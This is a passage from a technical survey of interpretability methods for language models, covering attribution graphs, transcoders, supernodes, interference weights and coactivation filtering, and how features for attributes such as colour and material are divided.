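where aₛ is the source's activity and w(s→t) is the connection weight, added up over every path through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The part that runs straight through the residual stream is the virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt.

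A "say Austin" feature promotes "Austin" as the next word. Suppose it receives input from three features: "Texas", with activity 4 and weight 0.5; "say a capital", with activity 3 and weight 0.4; and "Dallas", with activity 2 and weight 0.2. An error node adds 0.4. Each feature contributes its activity times its weight, so the total input is 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 4.0. Half of it comes from "Texas", 30% from "say a capital", and 10% each from "Dallas" and the error node.

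These shares cover only direct effects, and "Dallas" may also act through "Texas". To include indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" is 0.6 × 0.5 through "Texas" plus 0.1 directly, or 0.4 in total.

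By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. It typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The simplified graph has two main routes. On one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features. On the other, "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also activate "say Austin". A weaker shortcut leads to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

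Inhibiting each group in the original model confirmed that the two main routes are largely separate. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". General damage to the model would not produce this pattern. When "say a capital" was inhibited, the model answered with words that were not capitals.

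To swap Texas for California, the researchers made a second graph by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They found "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. The swap made the model answer "Sacramento" even though the prompt still contained "Dallas", so the new answer depended on the state that the features represented. Other swaps also worked, but places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

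Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to suit the results. However, their technique holds part of the network, up to a chosen layer, at the altered values. Within that part, the effects of one feature on another match the graph by construction, so the researchers treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

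Ameisen and colleagues also tested many pairs of features by comparing the influence the graphs predicted with how much the later feature changed when they ablated the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good but inexact guide to which connections matter most.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Supernodes are necessary because dictionary features are often narrower than the concepts in an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts, so representing the general concept requires combining several features into a supernode.

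Researchers usually group features by hand. They may combine features that are active on similar text, promote similar words or have similar connections, depending on the mechanism they want to explain. In one graph, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one unit because the model was completing an acronym and only the initial *D* mattered. Grouping by hand makes graphs readable but also subjective. For example, a group for Michael Jordan included a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to him. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

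*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that makes the manual work easier. It computes and prunes a graph for any prompt, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. The user clicks on a feature to see the text that activates it, pins the important features, groups them into labelled supernodes, and then changes their activity to test the explanation. Long prompts are still difficult to trace because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. For this reason, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes effects for only the 7,500 most influential features.

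An experienced researcher can need about two hours to interpret one prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replaced most of this work with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short "probe" prompts about the concepts in the original, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program records where each feature is most active across the probes and gives it one of four roles:

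- a detector for one word
- a detector for several related words
- a feature for a relation, active across a whole phrase
- a "say X" feature, active just before the word it promotes

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The program labelled one feature in the Dallas graph "say (capital)". The feature looked like a detector for "is", but on the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital".

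For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the program put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. This simplified graph had a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through grouped features. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from grouped features, averaged with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output.

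A graph can have a fairly high completeness score and a much lower replacement score. Suppose a token affects the output through a chain of two features, and that both features and the output get 80% of their input from the previous step and 20% from error. Completeness is 0.8, because 80% of the input at each step is explained. Replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because the 80% share is multiplied across all three steps.

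A human-made version of the Dallas graph scored 0.30 for replacement and 0.70 for completeness. It kept only 21 features, while the program's version kept 458. Both scores depend on which features a graph keeps, so comparing them doesn't show that the program is better at grouping. Shuffling the kept features among the supernodes would leave the scores practically unchanged, even if the groups became meaningless.

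Birardi and Paulo's swap tests are more informative about the groups. In these tests, the researchers tried to redirect the model from each of 49 other states to Texas and its capital, Austin. This worked for 40 states with the automatic "Texas" groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features matched for number and layer. Choosing the most influential features regardless of their labels worked for at most six states.

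They then tried every pair of states and three other kinds of question:

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

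These are best-case rates, since the researchers tried several combinations of groups and steering strengths for each pair. They gave the random features the same advantage, so the gap between the columns is still meaningful. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. Suppressing an answer is therefore weak evidence for a circuit, and redirecting the model to a particular new answer is much stronger evidence.

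A simpler approach is to have a language model group the features using written descriptions of them, as Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, and its groups scored as well as human ones on automated measures of interpretability. These results are surprisingly good, since Deng and colleagues found automatic descriptions of little help. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and used a language model to flag those worth human attention.

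### What the graph leaves out

The transcoder misses a substantial part of the model's activity. Ameisen and colleagues trained one for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%. Error nodes add the missing activity back without explaining it. They affect later features but have no inputs of their own, so a path can't be traced back past one.

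In some cases, error nodes hide the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Defenders of the method usually reply that error nodes at least show where activity is missing from the graph. A researcher can calculate the replacement and completeness scores before interpreting a graph, and distrust the graph if the scores are low. Researchers can also check it by changing a feature in the original model, where the missing activity is still present, but neither check shows what the error nodes contain.

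Freezing attention leaves a different kind of gap, because the method takes attention patterns as given. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but did not show how the model identified B as the correct option. The crucial step was in the attention pattern. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

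Graphs also omit inactive features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognises the subject of a question. To find them, the researchers compared pairs of prompts, one about a known subject such as Michael Jordan and one about an invented name such as "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active on at least one of the two.

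### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without computing it in the same way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order. In the toy model, a network computes absolute values, and the problem arises when the training data repeat one input.

Computing absolute values directly takes two units for each number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For the input (3, −2, 5), three of these units are active. But if this input appears very often in training, a transcoder can memorise it, using one feature to recognise the input and output (3, 2, 5). This gives the correct answer with one active feature instead of three, so the sparsity penalty favours it. If −2 becomes −1, the real network outputs (3, 1, 5), but the memorised feature can only scale its whole output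 up or down, so it cannot change one number alone.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a circuit because their features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, first posted in February 2026, demonstrates this in a small network whose true circuit is known. The network takes inputs of +1 or −1 and computes its output in several steps. The transcoder replaced those steps with a sum of one-step circuits that matched the network's behaviour.

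The sparsity penalty creates this incentive. If one feature computes an intermediate result and another uses it, the penalty applies to two active features. If an early feature writes the final result straight to the later layer, the penalty applies to only one. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar in a real model with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer showed a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits a stage in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. If the model really goes through that stage, the shorter graph is unfaithful.

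This objection casts more doubt on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin than on the "Texas" step. A transcoder's bias towards skipping intermediate steps might create a false shortcut, but it gives no reason to expect a false "Texas" step. The swap to California also supports that step independently.

The main control is to compare the effects of the same change in the original model and the patched one. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean changes in exactly the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries did not solve the problem and made it worse on some measures. Training transcoders to respond to changes as the model does, as well as to match its outputs, might help. Ameisen and colleagues are optimistic about optimising directly for faithfulness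 but have not yet done so.

Another control is to trace a mechanism that researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests GPT-2 Small on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder and found features that were active just before larger numbers, including one that responded to a date in Roman numerals.

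But the details differed from the known mechanism. The most influential feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could make 1762 more likely as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 1706 and 1714. The transcoder may have divided one comparison into many narrow features, or the right behaviour may emerge only when several features act together. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, reports that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings. That is good evidence that the method is repeatable, but the method could still divide a computation differently from the model.

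### Finding structure in random networks

Interpretability methods can also produce convincing explanations when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods of the time identified brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper collects similar results for neural networks, including apparently interpretable sparse autoencoder features in transformers with random weights. It also cites exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues, which found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour in toy models and found circuits in random networks.

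The paper's basic remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. A finding counts only to the extent that it exceeds the random network's result. Researchers can also randomise a single block, or use a partly trained version of the model, to find where a result comes from. When the paper applied the test to simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

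This critique most weakens evidence based on readable labels, because people can find a theme in the texts that activate a feature even if training never gave the feature a function. A successful swap is harder to dismiss, because a random network would not encode the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California. The random features that Birardi and Paulo used redirected almost no answers, which shows that the choice of features matters. They are only a partial control, however, because they came from a trained model, so the comparison does not measure how much apparent structure the same procedure would find in a random network.

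Random controls cannot show which of several circuits in a trained network is the right one. A model may have several circuits that can each produce the same answer. Ablating one may change nothing because another compensates, and two researchers could find different circuits that pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions for such cases.

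The Dallas prompt may be one of them, since the graph shows a shortcut alongside the route through Texas. The swap to California shows that the state features can determine the answer when researchers amplify them enough. To learn how much the model normally relies on them, researchers would have to block each route separately, at ordinary levels of activity, and measure how much the probability of "Austin" falls.

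## Reading connections that hold on every prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it cannot show whether a connection recurs on other prompts. "Texas" features might activate "say Austin" features in all sorts of text, or only in questions about capitals. Tracing thousands of prompts would help settle this, but it takes a lot of compute and could still miss rare connections. The alternative is to read connections from the weights, which are the same on every prompt. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies this approach to image models, partly to avoid the compute needed to trace a whole dataset. In language models, the main difficulty is that many of the largest connections have no useful effect.

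### The weight between two features

A transcoder feature *s* with activity aₛ has a direct effect of aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ) on a later feature *t*. Here dₛ is the decoder vector (write direction) of *s*, and eₜ is the encoder vector (read direction) of *t*. The dot product dₛ · eₜ is the virtual weight. In a cross-layer transcoder, *s* writes a separate vector to each later layer, so dₛ becomes the sum of the vectors it writes before *t* reads. The virtual weight excludes influence that passes through attention heads or other features.

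A stream with only two dimensions shows how unrelated features become connected. Suppose "Texas" writes (1, 0) and "say Austin" reads (1, 0), while "volcano" writes (0.6, 0.8) and "say lava" reads (0.6, 0.8). Each pair has a virtual weight of 1. The weight from "volcano" to "say Austin" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, although volcanoes have nothing to do with Austin. If "volcano" has activity 3, it adds 1.8 to the input of "say Austin". A threshold above 1.8 would keep "say Austin" off, so the connection would not affect the output, even though its weight is more than half that of the connection from "Texas".

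The model could remove this connection by making "volcano" write (0, 1) instead, but only while the plane holds just two features. Among any three directions in a plane, at least two overlap by 0.5 or more, ignoring sign. Useless connections that arise this way are called interference weights.

Discarding small weights does not get rid of interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to carry out a known set of connections among 128 features, with only 16 dimensions to represent them. The useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. They also trained two copies of a simpler network from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing copies therefore helps distinguish the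 two kinds of weights, but doing this for a large language model would mean training it twice.

Real models show signs of the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their 18-layer model and checked the connections between them against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that text. This suggests interference but does not prove it, because some of these connections may matter on text outside the sample.

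### Filtering by coactivation

A connection from "volcano" to "say Austin" matters little if the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of coactivation. The expected residual attribution (ERA) from feature *i* to a later feature *j* is

ERAᵢⱼ = E[ 1(aⱼ > 0) × aᵢ ] × Vᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight, E is an average over many tokens, and 1(aⱼ > 0) equals 1 when *j* is active and 0 when it is not. This is roughly what one would get by averaging the direct connection between the two features over a huge number of attribution graphs. Weak activity often has little to do with a feature's main meaning, so a target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which *j* is strongly active:

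TWERAᵢⱼ = ( E[aᵢ aⱼ] / E[aⱼ] ) × Vᵢⱼ

Suppose "say Austin" is active on five of 1,000 tokens, with activity 2 each time, and "Texas" has activity 4 on those five. If the virtual weight is 1, ERA is 5 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.02, and TWERA is (40 / 1,000) / (10 / 1,000) = 4, the average activity of "Texas" when "say Austin" is active. "Volcano" is inactive on all five tokens, so both of its scores are zero.

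Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the largest weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Sorting by TWERA instead removed many of these features and kept the ones that made sense, including one for ultimate frisbee.

TWERA removes interference, but it also gives high scores to many connections with tiny virtual weights because their features are so often active together. A feature for English text with activity 20 on every token and a virtual weight of 0.1 would score 2, half as much as "Texas", though its connection is ten times weaker. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) objects that this makes the results sensitive to the choice of text.

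TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the score is zero however strong the connection. Filtering by TWERA could therefore miss, for example, the connections that keep Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features off when the model recognises a subject.

Another way to reduce interference is to study a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. The circuit they had traced for 36 + 59 was therefore one case of a more general circuit. Addition is unusually easy to study, though, because researchers can list every possible input. Elsewhere, Ameisen and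 colleagues mostly found the connections hard to understand.

### Testing every weight in a small model

Coactivation is an indirect measure of whether a connection matters. A more direct test is to remove the connection and see whether the model's predictions change, for better or worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did this in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then wrote out every connection between inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), features and outputs.

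| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output token | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to output token | 17 million |
| Input to output token, through an attention head | 84 million |
| Input to feature, through an attention head | 84 million |
| Input to input, setting where a head attends | 105 million |

There are about 331 million of these weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters, so the weights cannot vary independently. For example, there are 17 million direct connections between the 4,096 tokens and the possible next tokens, but they all come from two tables with about 2.1 million entries in total, so changing one connection changes others.

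Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. **Effectiveness** is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimated it for every weight over 537 million tokens with the formula

effectiveness = ½ E[ Varₚ(a) ]

where *a* lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens (the logits), and Varₚ is the variance of those contributions under the model's output probabilities *p*. This approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight. For a weight *w* from a source with activity *s* to output token *j*, it simplifies to

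½ w² E[ s² pⱼ (1 − pⱼ) ]

Because of the last factor, a large weight can have almost no effect when other parts of the model have already made token *j* very unlikely. With a weight of 2 and a source activity of 1, the formula gives 0.5 if the model assigns token *j* a probability of 50%, but only 0.002 if it assigns 0.1%.

**Helpfulness** is the average change in the model's loss when researchers remove the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, in units called nats, so a weight is helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. For a weight to output token *j*, the change on each token of text is

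log( 1 − pⱼ (1 − e^(−sw)) ) + sw × [1 if *j* is correct, otherwise 0]

For a positive weight from an active source, the first term is always negative, because removing the weight gives the other tokens a larger share of the probability. The second term is positive but applies only when *j* is the correct token. A weight that promotes a token that is never correct can therefore only make the model's predictions worse.

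Turner and colleagues found such a weight while studying how the model predicts the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, but it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top results and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". This is strong evidence that interference weights exist in trained language models, and it doesn't depend on the quality of a learned dictionary because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

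The largest weights are sometimes helpful, as they were for a Chinese-text feature whose largest weights were to pieces of Chinese characters. But for a feature active on the endings of French and other European words, the largest weights promoted Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved the Arabic tokens down the list but left some harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones.

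Another feature was active on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights came from positions in the text. These weights hardly mattered, because input arriving through attention cancelled most of their effect. The most effective weights included strong negative ones from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces. Attention signals that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature off unless the current token is a line break. A filter based on coactivation would tend to discard those negative weights, but filtering by effectiveness keeps them because the researchers calculated what the feature would have done without each one.

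In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six groups, the most effective were helpful. Within each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Effectiveness is therefore good for finding important connections, but it cannot cleanly separate useful weights from interference, because helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness.

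### How many useful connections remain

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a short list of readable circuits. Turner and colleagues tested this by removing the least effective weights first, which worked far better than removing the smallest first. Removing 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million. When they kept only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, performance suffered badly.

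A better score probably wouldn't shorten the list much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Excluding those whose effect could be due to chance still left tens of per cent, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

Much of the clutter is interference, but even without it the list is far too long for people to read. Many of the helpful weights matter very little, so counting only the most helpful ones shortens the list. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still nearly three times the size of the original model, and the estimate doesn't include how the effects of removing many weights might combine.

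Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units. A model that needs millions of connections between individual tokens might need far fewer between broader categories, such as languages or parts of speech. They have not found such units. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components, is another attempt to find better units.

Some of the density may also be specific to this experiment, because several transcoder features had more than one meaning and the model was still improving when training stopped. But scaling up is unlikely to make the task easier. A dictionary of 30 million features, like the largest one for Haiku, has hundreds of trillions of possible pairs, so testing each connection separately is infeasible.

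### Describing a feature from its weights

Reading every connection may be impractical, but researchers can still use weights to study one feature at a time. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, connect each feature to the model's vocabulary. They multiply the feature's encoder vector by every token's embedding to see which input tokens should activate it. They then multiply its decoder vector by the output table to see which tokens it should promote. For example, one feature in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". This method requires no example text, and it describes what a feature does, whereas the usual labels describe only where it is active.

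To count features with a clear meaning of this kind, Liu and Deng checked whether a feature's top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and whether its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 passed these checks for output tokens. In Gemma 2, which uses the same embedding table for input and output tokens, such features were most common in the early and late layers. The exact share depends on the thresholds the researchers chose, but the pattern across layers was stable when they varied them. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate tables, features in early layers mostly recognised input tokens, while those in late layers mostly promoted output tokens.

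Ablation supported these descriptions. Liu and Deng switched off features that had passed the test and measured the change in the score of the token each feature promoted most strongly. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, the change was larger than for a similar feature that had failed.

They also measured how each feature should affect attention in the next layer, which ordinary virtual weights leave out. A feature can change which earlier tokens a position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. Switching off features that specialise in either role changed the relevant attention far more than switching off comparable features did. In Gemma 2, features with a clear link to output tokens tended to have weaker connections to attention, so descriptions based only on output tokens may miss much of what the other features do.

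*Circuit Insights* gives a better idea of how often weights are enough to describe a feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues looked for unusually strong connections from tokens and earlier features to each transcoder feature. They then ran the model on the suggested tokens and kept those that activated the feature. This produced a description for 59% of features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. The descriptions were about as good as those based on example text, and often clearer. Most of the remaining features seem to depend on context, which reaches them through attention. Descriptions based on example text were also poor for these features.

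### Matching features across layers

A strong virtual weight can mean that one feature helps to compute another, or that both represent the same information at different depths. To identify features that persist, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev et al.) compares write directions with one another rather than with read directions. It takes a feature from the residual stream after one layer of Gemma 2 2B and searches for the closest direction in each of three other dictionaries: the stream before that layer, the layer's MLP output and its attention output. The similarities suggest where the feature came from.

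| Similarity to the earlier stream | Similarity to MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried forward from the previous layer |
| High | High | Carried forward and processed by this layer |
| Low | High | Created by this layer |
| Low | Low | Not explained by this method |

Repeating the search layer by layer produces a chain of features. One chain led from a layer 24 feature for scientific terminology back through several features for particle physics. Across the model, new features became less common after layer 18, and most features in those later layers had been carried forward from earlier ones. The method could therefore help separate copies from distinct features in groups found by coactivation, such as the China group that runs through nearly all of Gemma's layers.

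Similar directions alone do not prove that one feature causes another. Laptev and colleagues tested for a causal link by removing an earlier matched feature and checking whether the later one switched off. The later feature switched off more often when they removed its closest match than when they removed one chosen at random from its top five. Its activity also fell more when it had only one active predecessor than when it had several, which suggests that features with several sources can partly make up for losing one.

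### Training for fewer connections

The methods so far interpret the connections in a finished dictionary. Researchers can instead train the dictionary to have simpler connections. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's features to predict which features would be active in the next layer and how strongly, starting at the last layer and working backwards. Across eight models, features in adjacent layers corresponded more closely than with other methods. They caution that this is partly what they trained for, and that the weights between features show potential connections rather than exact causal effects. For example, even a strong connection has no effect on a token if the feature it leads to isn't among the 32 most active for that token.

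*Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a more direct approach. Each virtual weight has a switch that is either on or off for all text. Training penalises every switch left on, so only connections that help reproduce the original model's activity should remain. Unlike a filter based on coactivation, this method can preserve inhibition, because a useful negative weight can stay on.

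In Pythia-70M, many of the resulting features and connections made sense, but allowing fewer connections made the copy less accurate. Many features also stopped activating entirely during training. One feature for capitalised words after "of" still had 169 incoming connections, most from features for "of" in different contexts. The dictionary had split one useful input into many, so the connections could not be sparse. The post's author doubts that the results so far offer much more insight than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary, and expects clear gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

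Researchers can also train the language model itself with most of its weights fixed at zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in such models than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating the few units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary. But making the weights sparser reduces a model's capability, and Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which small, readable circuits did not faithfully reflect the model's computation. A circuit in a sparse model also may not exist in an ordinary one. The 2025 paper tries to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps that translate each model's activity into the other's.

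## How colour, material and other attribute features are divided up

Researchers can also use connections to tell apart features that look alike. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary findings from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a language model for the colour of grass. Two of the active transcoder features seemed to represent green. Both were in the middle layers, fired on the same token of the prompt, promoted words for green and responded most strongly to code that mentioned the colour. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged.

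The researchers then looked at which later features each one fed, ranking the connections by TWERA, which weights them by coactivation. The feature that made no difference to the answer mainly feeds features for hex codes, the six-character strings that specify colours on web pages. The other feeds features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". So they ran the reverse test, asking for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the hex feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. Goel and colleagues don't report whether inhibiting the naming feature leaves the hex answer intact, so the two uses of green may not be fully separate.

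A question about the colour of a sapphire activated three features that all looked related to blue. The first fed into features for naming blue, the second concerned red, green and blue as a group, as in screen colours, and the third seemed to be about colour in general. Inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from "blue" to "red", but inhibiting either of the others did not change it.

To test the idea more widely, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and scored the results as

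(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 is perfect, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, the ranking was barely better than guessing. Later features helped, but a score of 0.355 still puts the correct feature between second and third out of five. Ten groups are also too few to tell how large the improvement is. The individual interventions are stronger evidence that features with the same apparent meaning can have different functions.

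"The same feature" can therefore mean several things. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity of direction, of activity and of effect on the output. They prove that two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map *J*, then

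similarity of effect = similarity of activity × cos(J d₁, J d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two directions. Two green features that always fire together have an activity similarity of up to 1. If the cosine between their effects is only 0.1, their similarity of effect is at most 0.1. Real models are not linear, but the formula shows why matching activity is not enough.

### Features for wood, steel and gold

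Material features show a similar division. Neuronpedia labels one feature from an early layer of GPT-2 Small "references to wood in various contexts". Besides "wood", it promotes "worker", "working" and "blocks", which could complete words such as "woodworker". Neuronpedia labels another feature in the same dictionary "references to wood or wooden structures", but this one promotes "mere", "hurst", "vale" and "bridge", which look like the endings of place names such as Woodbridge. The two lists overlap a little and show only direct effects on the output, so confirming the difference would require a steering test like the one for green.

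Material features also differ in how general they are. A late-layer feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "metal", "wooden", "plastic", "steel" and "glass", and is active on 0.76% of tokens in Neuronpedia's sample. A narrower feature in Gemma 2 2B promotes "steel", "metal" and "iron", and is active on 0.31% of tokens in Neuronpedia's sample. A GPT-2 Small feature for gold is active on only 0.009%. Neuronpedia's list of the words it promotes includes both things made of gold ("medal", "coins" and "jewelry") and words that follow "gold" ("smith" and "fish").

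These examples show that a feature family can span several levels, with features for the whole category, for its members, and for different uses of one member's name. The examples come from different models and dictionaries, so they don't form a single tree from materials to metals to gold.

A family can also be divided by how the information enters the model. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared features for the colour red in an image with features for the written word "RED". The two groups overlapped only partly in both early and late layers. The word had more features than the colour in the early layers and fewer in the late ones.

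### "Red" and "circle", or "red circle"

A network might store colour and shape separately or have one unit for each combination. With five colours and three shapes, separate storage needs 5 + 3 = 8 units, while one unit per combination needs 5 × 3 = 15. Olah also describes a dense code that uses only four on-off neurons, whose 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns are enough to cover all 15 combinations.

The eight-neuron code saves space through what Olah calls composition, in which each neuron has its own meaning and the neurons combine freely. The four-neuron code saves space through an extreme form of superposition, in which each coloured shape has an arbitrary pattern and no neuron stands for a colour or a shape. Composition and superposition compete for the same patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so *m* on-off neurons can represent at most *m* such features.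 The same neurons can represent 2ᵐ items if only one is present at a time.

Real features fall between these extremes, since most combinations are rare or impossible. For example, if a shape has only one colour, the colour features never need to be active together, so they can share dimensions with one another while staying separate from the shape features.

Combination units take more room, but they record which colour belongs to which shape when several are present.

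It is hard to tell which code a network uses. A common test is to train a linear probe to detect red. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's activity. It succeeds if the network has a unit for red, but also if the network has only combination units, because it can add up "red circle", "red triangle" and "red square". Olah argues that a network with only combination units shouldn't be described as having a red feature.

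### Why training favours composed features

A sparse autoencoder seems to offer a way to find out, but its training has a bias of its own. Suppose the model stores "red" and "circle" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. The activation vector is

x = d_red + d_circle

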